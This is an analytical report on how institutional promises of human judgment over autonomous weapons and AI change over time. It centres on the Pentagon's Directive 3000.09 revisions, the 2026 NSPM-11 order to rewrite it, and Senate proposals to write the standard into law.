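# How institutional commitments to human judgment over autonomous systems change over time

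## What was promised, and how a written promise can change

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that, once a person starts it, chooses and carries out its next steps without waiting for instructions. Examples include a ship's gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles and an AI agent that rewrites a company's software overnight. Since 2012, armies, groups of states and AI companies have promised in writing that people will keep control over such systems. Many have since revised their promises, loosening some and tightening others. In other cases, the wording stayed the same but the practice changed.

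The promises fall into three kinds. In military policy, a defence ministry binds its own staff, as the Pentagon does in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In agreements between states, governments bind themselves to one another, or try to, as in the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In company policy, an AI developer publishes what customers may not do with its models, or sets out in a frontier safety framework which safeguards it will apply as the models become more dangerous. Promises of different kinds sometimes conflict, as when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out in February 2026 over the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

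### Who decides to fire

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), because a person picks the target and the missile then homes in on its own. The Pentagon also recognises operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets by themselves but which an operator can override.

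Academics more often talk about a decision loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. The first roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class and the second its operator-supervised class, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026. The same hardware can fit either description. The arms company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. So a weapon's autonomy depends partly on engineering and partly on a standing order, which someone can change in an afternoon. The engineering isn't new either, since the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s.

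There are two competing standards for how much control people should keep. The American standard, in force since 2012, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has never had a fixed threshold. The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Since 2013, campaigners and many states have promoted a rival standard, meaningful human control, under which people should have control over individual attacks.

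The Harpy drone shows how judgment differs from control. A commander who studies an area, concludes that it holds only enemy radars and releases the drone over it has exercised judgment, arguably at an appropriate level. But nobody has controlled the attack on any particular radar, which supporters of meaningful human control would question. Their phrase is vague too, and Just Security calls the two equally ambiguous. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) treats the American wording as a missed opportunity because the Pentagon kept the ambiguity when it reissued its directive after ten years.

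### How rules change without anyone repealing them

Political scientists developed terms for this kind of problem while studying pensions and health insurance. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that American social programmes had kept their formal rules, but that the risks people faced had grown and the programmes covered a shrinking share of them. He called this drift, meaning a change in a policy's effect without significant change in its structure. His argument challenged the view, held by most scholars of the welfare state by the early 2000s, that it had survived the cuts of the previous decades more or less intact.

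His best example is a 1974 law on workplace benefits. One clause, which hardly anyone noticed at the time, barred states from regulating health plans that employers financed directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the law, which they did fairly easily. Drift of this sort can be deliberate even when it looks like an accident of changing times.

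Streeck and Thelen, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2005 book on the economies of rich democracies, made a related complaint about their colleagues, who tended to understate change or to file it under minor adjustment. Five years later Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, set out four types:

- **Displacement.** New rules push out the old ones, suddenly or over years.
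- **Layering.** Reformers add new rules on top of old ones or beside them. A school system that keeps its neighbourhood schools but adds vouchers may in time starve those schools.
- **Drift.** The rules stay and the world around them moves. Japan's ruling party left electoral districts alone while voters moved to the cities, and so kept the countryside over-represented.
- **Conversion.** The rules stay and people put them to a new use, as when the YMCA turned from a religious mission into a community organisation.

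This report uses plainer terms for changes to promises about human control. Displacement is *replacement*, where the promiser withdraws a commitment and another instrument takes its place. Conversion is *reinterpretation*, where the text stays the same but those who apply it read it differently. Hacker's drift is *erosion in practice*, where the text and its official reading stay the same but speed, scale or a shortage of staff leaves less room for human judgment. Layering may be either a *rewording* that adds an exception or a conditional clause (a term that lets a party relax its commitment if others do not keep a similar one), or a separate contract that overrides a company's published policy for one customer.

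Here *drift* means any change over time in what a written commitment requires in practice, whether or not its text changes. This definition is broader than Hacker's or Mahoney and Thelen's, and it includes all the processes just named. Drift can strengthen a commitment as well as weaken it. When Congress created the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, it made the agency weak more or less by design. Officials and civil rights groups then took cases to court, and the courts read the law so broadly that, according to Mahoney and Thelen, a weak statute became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

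Both works try to predict which kind of change a promise will undergo, based on how easily opponents can block a formal change and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who apply it. They differ on which kind of change to expect from each combination of these two factors.

| Situation | Hacker | Mahoney and Thelen |
|---|---|---|
| Change easy to block, little discretion | Drift | Layering |
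| Change easy to block, much discretion | Conversion | Drift |
| Change hard to block, little discretion | Layering | Displacement |
| Change hard to block, much discretion | Revision or repeal | Conversion |

They disagree on every row, partly over what a veto can block. Mahoney and Thelen assume that whoever can block a new text can also block a new reading of the old one, so a vague rule with strong defenders changes only through neglect. That may hold inside one legislature. It looks doubtful for a treaty among armies, where any state can refuse a new text but none can veto how another state's officers read the existing one. Hacker's box seems the better guess there. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, add a more basic worry that work on drift, conversion and layering had not produced clear indicators for recognising them. The vocabulary is useful for sorting cases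 but weak for forecasting, and finding out what happened to a particular promise requires comparing the texts.

### Comparing two versions

Length is a poor guide to how strong a commitment is, since a single sentence can hold a strict prohibition. Counting verbs is somewhat better. *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) describes a project called RegData that measures regulation by counting words of obligation such as "shall" and "must". But such counts can also mislead. In the key sentence of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), weapons "shall be designed" to allow human judgment, and in the 2023 version they "will be designed" to allow it. A program that counts "shall" would record a lost obligation. The think tank CNAS (2023) wrote that the language had not changed, and on substance this is the better reading, because the sentence states department policy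 in both versions and nothing else in it changed.

A finer tool is the grammar of institutions, which Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised in the 1990s and which Radaelli and Rangoni summarise. It splits a rule into five parts: the people it applies to; the verb that permits, obliges or forbids; the action; the conditions; and the penalty for breaking it (the "or else"). A statement without a penalty counts as a norm, not a full rule. Most promises of self-restraint that name no penalty would therefore count as norms, which is one reason to look closely at who supervises them. Scholars of international law also ask how much authority the parties give outsiders to interpret and apply the text.

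These ideas give seven questions for comparing any two versions of a written promise. Whom does the text bind? How strong is the verb? What act does the text cover? What triggers the duty? What are the exceptions? Who may waive the duty? Who checks that it is met?

Take an invented navy with armed, unmanned patrol boats. Its first rule reads:

> Naval commanders shall not let an unmanned boat at sea fire on any target unless an operator has approved that target. The minister may waive this rule in writing. Commanders shall report each firing to the fleet.

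Three years later the navy publishes a second version:

> Whenever an unmanned boat is on patrol, naval commanders and contractors will not let it fire on a crewed vessel unless an operator has approved that vessel or the group it belongs to. If the radio link fails during an attack on the fleet, the boat may fire without approval. A fleet commander may waive this rule. An inspector from outside the fleet shall review each firing.

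| Question | First version | Second version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Naval commanders | Commanders and contractors | Tighter |
| How strong is the verb? | "shall not" | "will not" | Probably none |
| What act does it cover? | Firing on any target without approval of that target | Firing on a crewed vessel without approval of it or its group | Looser in two ways |
| What triggers it? | The boat is at sea | The boat is on patrol | Looser: transits and trials drop out |
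| What are the exceptions? | None | Radio failure during an attack | Looser |
| Who may waive it? | The minister, in writing | A fleet commander | Looser |
| Who checks? | Commanders report on themselves | An outside inspector | Tighter |

Adding up the last column would be a mistake. The outside inspector is a real gain, perhaps the largest change on the page, but can only hold the fleet to the current rule, which covers less than it did before. Definitions matter as much as the operative sentence. If an annex let "group" mean every vessel in a strait, the approval requirement would have almost no effect.

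The seven questions also don't cover changes made outside the text. Suppose the navy keeps the first version word for word but goes from one operator per boat to one operator for every forty boats. An operator still approves each target, but in about two seconds. Radaelli and Rangoni report that some policy scholars now include the staff, money and procedures behind a regulation when they measure how strict it is, since a government can dismantle a rule by cutting those and leaving the text alone. The equivalent for promises of human control is to find out how many decisions each operator faces and how much time they have for each one.

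### Correction or weakening

Loosening a rule can be a correction rather than a retreat, because the first version may have been wrong. A revision that allows nothing the old text would have forbidden has weakened nothing. If it does allow something the old text would have forbidden, it is a correction when the original drafters would have accepted the reason for the change beforehand, and a weakening when they would not.

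American water law contains a working version of this test. Plants that discharge waste into rivers need permits, and the law bars regulators from relaxing certain limits in those permits, which EPA, the US environmental regulator, calls backsliding. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) lists exceptions, including one for new information that was not available when the regulator issued the permit and that "would have justified a less stringent effluent limitation". Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information. This exclusion is worth borrowing, because without it a ministry could rewrite its own doctrine and cite the new doctrine as its reason for loosening a promise, without having learned anything new about the world.

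In the invented navy, suppose the drafters wrote "any target" when every hostile boat carried a crew, and their notes show that they feared a machine would kill people by mistake. Then an enemy starts sending explosive boats with nobody aboard. Dropping uncrewed targets from the rule is a correction, even though it lets the navy do something the old text forbade, because the drafters would have accepted the reason for the change. The exception for radio failure is a weakening if the navy's stated reason is that a rival fleet has abandoned its own approval rule, and if the drafting record shows that the drafters considered a conditional clause and left it out, since they foresaw this reason and rejected it.

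The evidence has to date from the time of the original promise, because ministries and companies usually revise their own texts and can always claim years later that the new reason would have been acceptable from the start.

Even when a record exists, it sometimes doesn't settle whether the people who agreed to a rule would have accepted a later change. The second version lets an operator approve a whole group of vessels at once, which the old text clearly forbade. The navy explains that enemies now attack in swarms too fast for one-by-one approval. Suppose the original rule was a bargain between lawyers and admirals. The lawyers wanted a person to look at each vessel because fishing boats resemble attackers on a screen. The admirals only wanted to be sure that the navy, and not a contractor's software, decided when to fire. The admirals would have accepted the swarm argument but the lawyers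 would not, so the question has no single answer. Bargains of this kind are common because people can agree on a rule while wanting different things from it.

When a text is vague, we can't answer even the first question, whether its original wording forbade the later practice. Suppose one American officer in 2013 took "appropriate levels of human judgment" to mean approving every target, and another in 2026 took it to mean approving a patrol area. Both readings fit the 2012 wording, because the United States said in 2016 that the right level depends on circumstances. The 2023 text again left the phrase unexplained, as the Arms Control Association observed. Evidence of drift from such a promise has to come from the definitions and review procedures around the phrase, and from what operators do.

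## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, version by version

Directive 3000.09 has had two full versions, and the Pentagon was due to issue a third in September 2026. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. The Pentagon reissued it in 2017 without changing its substance. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Biden, signed the second, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), in January 2023.

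The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or block their development, though people have often taken it for a ban. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that Human Rights Watch described the 2012 text as the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some leaders inside the Pentagon thought it was a bureaucratic barrier to building them. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. "It's not a policy of self-restraint," Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said in the same article.

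The directive binds the Pentagon to a procedure. The Pentagon promised to design weapons that allow for human judgment, to test them under realistic conditions, and to send some of them to three senior officials for approval. Breaching the directive would mostly mean skipping one of these steps.

### What changed in 2023

The 2023 text runs to 24 pages against 15 in 2012, but many of the edits are small. These are the ones that matter most for human judgment:

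| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons "shall be designed" to allow it | Weapons "will be designed" to allow it | None |
| Who operates an autonomous weapon | A "human operator" | An "operator", meaning a person | None |
| A weapon that cannot finish an attack as intended | Must stop or "seek" an operator's input | Must stop or "obtain" an operator's input | Slightly tighter |
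| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| What testing has to achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
| Retesting after later changes | Every change | Every change, as the testing director directs | Looser |
| Weapons with an optional autonomous mode | No mention | Senior review, unless another exemption applies | Clearer, probably tighter |
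| Approved weapons that change substantially | No mention | A new senior review | Tighter |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Only those protecting crewed bases and vehicles, on the spot | Also those working over a network or protecting uncrewed vehicles | Looser |
| Lost communications | A specific design rule | No specific rule | Looser |
| Artificial intelligence | No mention | Five ethical principles; technology that staff can audit | Tighter |
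| Asking for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials | Looser |

Human Rights Watch objected to the replacement of "shall" with "will" in the central sentence, because "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while "will" only suggests that something is certain to happen. An unnamed Pentagon official replied that nobody had intended a change in meaning, and the department's style guide does tell drafters not to use "shall".

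The removal of the word "human" is less alarming than it looks, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", almost the same as the 2012 entry. Paul Scharre (2023) wrote "No need to worry about bots controlling bots!" in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the new text. He had led the group that drafted the original directive.

#### Weapons that skip the senior review

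Under both versions, most weapons do not need the senior officials' review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are jammers and similar devices that use non-lethal force against equipment. Automatic defences under human supervision are also exempt. The Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot, for example, can fire by themselves at incoming missiles when an attack is too fast or involves too many missiles for a crew to handle. The exemption does not allow these defences to select people as targets. That limit is explicit in the 2012 text and follows from the 2023 text's restriction of the exemption to "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment.

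In 2012 this exemption applied only to defending bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 text widened it in two ways. First, the weapon can now protect people over a network and no longer has to be where they are. Scharre notes that under the old requirement, people had physical control of the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Second, a supervised weapon may now defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels without special approval. For these vehicles and vessels, the drafters also left out the condition that the weapon be used for local defence against sudden or massed attacks.

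Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work" in the new exemption. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies. It could have an automatic cannon without senior approval, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have people inside.

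Part of this loosening could be seen as a correction. A navy has good reason to protect its uncrewed ships from missiles, and the 2012 drafters might well have accepted that reason. But it only justifies extending the old exemption to those ships, and does not explain why the condition about local defence disappeared.

Other edits bring more weapons into the review. A semi-autonomous weapon now loses its exemption if it is meant to work autonomously in any mode. An approved weapon must go through review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential". It matters most for weapons that run on software, since an update can turn an approved weapon into a rather different one without any change to the hardware. According to Human Rights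 Watch, the stricter treatment of modified systems could also address an old complaint that the first armed drones were not properly reviewed because they had started out as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

#### When the radio link fails

The 2012 text required designers to build semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that, if communications weakened or failed, the weapons would not start choosing and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An engineer could test this rule directly, but the 2023 text does not include it.

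Part of the 2012 rule survives indirectly. A weapon designed to choose its own targets if it loses its communications link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. Even in 2012, a weapon that broke the rule could go forward if senior officials approved it, so the change is smaller than it looks. But the rule now depends on what a weapon's makers intend rather than on what the weapon does, so a semi-autonomous weapon that might start choosing targets because of a fault comes only under the general duty to minimise failures.

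The harder case is a weapon that defends a base and is supervised over a network. Breaking Defense concluded that if the network goes down and no supervisor is on site, the weapon may still fire. This could save lives if an enemy jams American networks just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires by mistake, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

The glossary, however, suggests the opposite. A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators intervene and stop an attack, including when the weapon fails, and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On this reading, a weapon that nobody can reach is not operator-supervised and does not qualify for the exemption. The definitions seem to favour this stricter reading, but readers of the 2023 directive have to infer it from three separate entries, whereas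 the 2012 directive covered lost links on uncrewed platforms in a single sentence.

#### Testing and failure

In 2012 the Pentagon promised that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated. In 2023 it promised "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times in the new text and not at all in the old one. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both consider the new wording weaker, and it is, but it is also more honest, since no amount of testing can ensure how a complex machine will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. How much the weaker wording matters depends on who decides what is sufficient. The 2023 text makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Those thresholds would give "sufficient" a numerical meaning if the department set them and kept to them.

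The definition of failure has a similar new passage. Minimising failures now means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the passage specifies that it does not mean never attacking. Human Rights Watch replied that never attacking is sometimes right, for instance when a weapon operates without meaningful human control.

The 2023 rules for retesting also leave more to discretion. The 2012 text required a specific kind of software test after every change, to check whether it had broken any safety feature, and a further test of each new operating state. Under the 2023 text, the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, decides much of this case by case. Scharre welcomes the flexibility because methods of testing software change fast. But the commitment to retesting now depends on how active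 the testing office is.

However, the 2023 text also added requirements. Testing requirements now apply whichever acquisition route a programme takes. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use after it enters service. Before a weapon is fielded, its developers must show that they can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attacks within the time its commander intended, and the 2023 version also requires it to stay within the intended area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That is true, but the bounds depend on the commander's intent, and the directive sets no maximum duration or area.

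Human Rights Watch raised two further objections to the wording. One concerns the definition of "unintended engagement", which the directive exists to prevent. The 2012 version defined it as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new definition leaves out indirect harm, such as damage to infrastructure that civilians depend on. The Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. Both versions explicitly include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so the practical difference is probably slight.

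The other objection is that the drafters deleted several references to "control", a word American diplomats have repeatedly objected to in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Most of the deleted phrases concerned unauthorised parties taking over a weapon rather than a commander's control over an attack. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires control over the choice of targets, though the wording changed from "human control" in the 2012 version to "operator control" in the 2023 version.

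#### The AI principles

The 2012 text did not mention artificial intelligence. The 2023 text includes the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, in part, that people can switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles already applied across the department, but Scharre says it had been unclear how they related to the directive. The senior officials now have to check for consistency with the principles at both stages of the review. Designers also have to use technology and data that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which is demanding for weapons that run on neural networks.

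The text became stricter here too, by requiring consistency with a separate Responsible AI strategy from 2022. The Pentagon can rewrite that strategy at any time, which would change what the directive requires without changing its text.

### The senior review, step by step

The review is the part of the directive that can actually stop a weapon. Since 2023 it has worked as follows:

1. The military service or agency that wants the weapon works out whether an exemption applies. Acquisition rules have to make it document any claim of exemption, both before formal development and before fielding. If in doubt, it can ask the new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice.
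2. If no exemption applies, it sends a request to the under secretary of defense for policy.
3. Before formal development, three officials must all approve: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check seven points. One is whether the design allows appropriate human judgment in the way that forces plan to use the weapon, and another is whether it takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. A preliminary legal review must also be complete.
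4. Before fielding, the officials check seven points again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research. By now the service has to show results, where before it could show plans, and lawyers must have finished a full legal review.
5. If the weapon later changes substantially, both stages start again.

Laboratory work and early experiments come before step 3 and need no approval under the directive. When Breaking Defense wrote about the revision in 2023, the most advanced American programmes, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ships, were still at this stage. The 2023 text closed one gap by defining "fielding" to include prototypes in operational use, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype while troops fight with it.

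The directive has required both approvals since it was issued in 2012, but the original version listed only five points to check at the first stage and six at the second, and the third approver was the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, not the vice chairman. The 2012 version also didn't explain how to begin a review. Scharre told Breaking Defense that it wasn't clear whom to talk to or how to start the process. Nothing in the acquisition system made a programme manager ask whether a weapon needed the review, so one could go unreviewed by oversight.

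The flowchart and the working group were the remedy. The group advises but has no vote, and it includes representatives of the approving officials, the department's lawyers, its AI office, its testing office and the staff of the Joint Chiefs. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the changes would help weapons through the process by giving commanders and project managers something close to a green light: "It makes it easier." His view is compatible with fewer weapons escaping review, because a clear procedure brings more weapons into review and also gets more of them approved.

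#### Waivers

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre describes this clause as a way to bypass the approval process entirely. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Two edits in 2023 loosened the waiver clause. The 2012 version appears to require the three approving officials to request a waiver together. Under the 2023 version, any one of four officials can request one, so an under secretary who expects a colleague to object can go straight to the deputy secretary. The 2012 clause also said that a waiver could not cover the legal review, and the 2023 clause has no such exception. Another part of the directive and separate Pentagon directives still require legal reviews of autonomous weapons, so a waiver probably doesn't end that requirement. Even so, it is odd that the drafters removed the only fixed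 safeguard in the clause.

Nothing in the directive lets lawmakers see how often officials use waivers, but a later law gives them some idea by requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress of them.

#### How often anyone has used the review

In March 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet had to put any weapon through the senior review, the directive's main safeguard. Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or any weapon that did had received a waiver. Scharre's account of the missing box suggests a third, that nobody had asked whether a weapon needed the review.

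Since 2023 the public has known less about the directive's weapon reviews. The Department of Defense's announcement of the new text, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, states its commitment to being "a transparent global leader". Five days later, at a briefing for campaigners, an official declined to say whether any weapon had ever gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes several more attempts to learn about the reviews that year. In August a senior official said that the department had started the process under the new text but that the details were classified. In September a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and gave no reason when DefenseScoop asked again.

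The Pentagon stopped giving the total number of reviews just as the procedure became workable. Secrecy about individual weapons is understandable, but the spokesperson gave a total in 2019 without naming any weapon, and outsiders would need only a total to learn whether the review is in use.

### How large the revision was

Officials played the revision down. Horowitz spoke of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said the timing came from a bureaucratic rule that requires the department to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), "the core of the directive remains unchanged." Kahn, an outside analyst, also thought the update clarified the directive without substantially changing it.

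Human Rights Watch agreed that the Pentagon had not radically changed its policy, but saw this as the problem. By 2023 more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary, with bans on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest. The revised directive still contained no absolute bans. It allowed weapons that target people if senior officials approved them or the deputy secretary waived the review. It also applied only to the Pentagon, not to the CIA, which has taken an active part in drone strikes.

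Officials compared the new text with the old one, while Human Rights Watch compared it mainly with the treaty it wants. "Clarification" is a fair word for the working group, the flowchart and most of the new definitions, but the revision also made substantive changes. It exempted weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, which before January 2023 had needed the approval of three senior officials, and it added reviews for modified weapons. Overall, the revision made the review stricter but exempted more defensive weapons from it.

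### A standard that is flexible on purpose

The United States defends "appropriate levels of human judgment" on the grounds that no single level suits every weapon. When dozens of missiles attack a Patriot battery at once, some would get through if a person had to approve every shot, so the useful human decision comes earlier, when an officer decides to switch on the automatic mode. With a weapon that hunts for vehicles near a town, a person may need to look at each target. A fixed rule for both would either forbid a kind of missile defence that the United States has used for decades or give the town hardly any protection. Kahn similarly argues that bans risk missing the most common military uses of autonomy and leaving loopholes for states that want to go ahead anyway.

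The 2023 text puts a little more of this reasoning into the review. In 2012, officials considered human judgment only in the weapon's design. They now also have to consider it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", so they are supposed to ask what level of human judgment is appropriate for a particular use.

This flexibility makes a breach hard to prove. Suppose an approved autonomous weapon destroys a bus because its software mistook the bus for a missile launcher. To prove that human judgment fell short of the appropriate level, a critic has to know what that level was, and the directive doesn't specify it. The reviewing officials may have written it down for this weapon, but their file is not public, and the Pentagon won't confirm that a review took place.

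Another difficulty is that the central sentence requires weapons to "be designed to allow" judgment but does not require the commander to exercise it. If the bus weapon gave its commander every chance to check the target area and the commander never looked, the design still complied. Apart from obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, the directive asks the commander only to use "appropriate care", which again raises the question of what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch pointed out that neither version settles who decides that.

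A critic could more easily prove a violation of the directive's procedural rules than of its well-known sentence on human judgment. In principle, a critic could show that a service fielded a weapon without the three approvals, that no lawyer reviewed it, that nobody certified its operators as trained, or that it kept attacking outside the area its commander had set. Almost every requirement in the directive that someone could be caught breaking is procedural, so edits to the exemptions and the waiver clause can change what the Pentagon has promised more than a new adjective in the sentence on human judgment would.

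### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. Section 3(a) gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. The department must then review the directive every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

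Reviewing the directive every year instead of every ten years lets the Pentagon quickly fix bad rules, such as the confusing one on lost communications. It also gives officials who find a rule inconvenient ten chances a decade to loosen it, instead of one.

The memorandum contains little about what the update should say. The new text is meant to make the military adopt AI deliberately and in ways that respect the "chain of command", and it must fit the policy in section 2. That policy requires agencies to speed up their use of AI and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable and controllable. Someone could therefore cite it to argue for either cutting or keeping the senior review.

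The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment". Its closest term is "chain of command", defined as the line of properly designated individuals who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". The chain of command determines who may give an order, whereas human judgment concerns how much a person thinks before force is used. If a properly authorised general releases a swarm that picks its own targets over a whole province, the release complies with the chain of command, but that doesn't establish that anyone has exercised an appropriate level of judgment over the swarm's attacks.

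The memorandum also defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This resembles having a human on the loop, but the definition applies to AI systems in general, and corrective action might come after an attack as well as before it.

The memorandum calls for an update to the directive but does not tell the Pentagon to drop the sentence on human judgment, and a new directive could easily include both human judgment and the chain of command. Replacing human judgment with the chain of command would be a much larger change than any made in 2023. The emphasis on the chain of command may also partly reflect concern that AI companies might switch off or restrict systems the military relies on, which the memorandum covers as prominently as the risk of machines disobeying officers.

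Section 3(f) repeals National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, and its "associated guidance". The repeal took effect at once, but a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due 90 days later, so agencies had neither the old guidance nor the new for up to three months. The repeal did not cover Directive 3000.09. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the new memorandum reversed multiple Biden-era oversight requirements.

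The order started a small debate about what the update should contain, mostly over definitions. Just Security argued in July for a limited revision of the existing terms. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wanted a broader revision, and its *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated text appears to be public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it. The 2023 version remains the one to use until a new text replaces it.

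The department has meanwhile moved quickly on the weapons themselves. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots in all the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set the next milestones, including guidance to the forces by 4 December, the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027 and a working command by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The milestones Vincent reports do not include a new directive on autonomy.

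### Congress tries to put the standard into law

A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He argued from military interest more than ethics. If a hastily fielded weapon killed allied troops or local civilians, the host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who understood this could try to trick a weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff working on civilian harm. The safeguards he wanted to protect included the limit on area, which had been in the directive for only three years.

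The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June and which includes a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the section's language to a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language into the base text. The draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

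The draft would write the existing review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". But it would also require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment, which goes beyond designing weapons that allow it. In the bus example, the department would fall short of this requirement if the commander had the chance to look but didn't.

The draft also spells out what the standard requires of a weapon:

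- human operators can supervise it;
- there is a way to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- the people controlling it receive adequate monitoring data;
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- it operates in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The first two items would change the most. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials may approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises after launch. If the Senate's list applied to every autonomous weapon, a human on the loop would become the legal minimum. The record of how the weapon chose its targets would help with the problem of proof, because investigators could use it to reconstruct why the software mistook a bus for a launcher. Another provision, a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses,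 would also help.

A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, because only Congress can amend a law, while a deputy secretary can sign a new directive. NSPM-11 also has to be carried out "consistent with applicable law". The bill would still leave "appropriate" undefined and would rely on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

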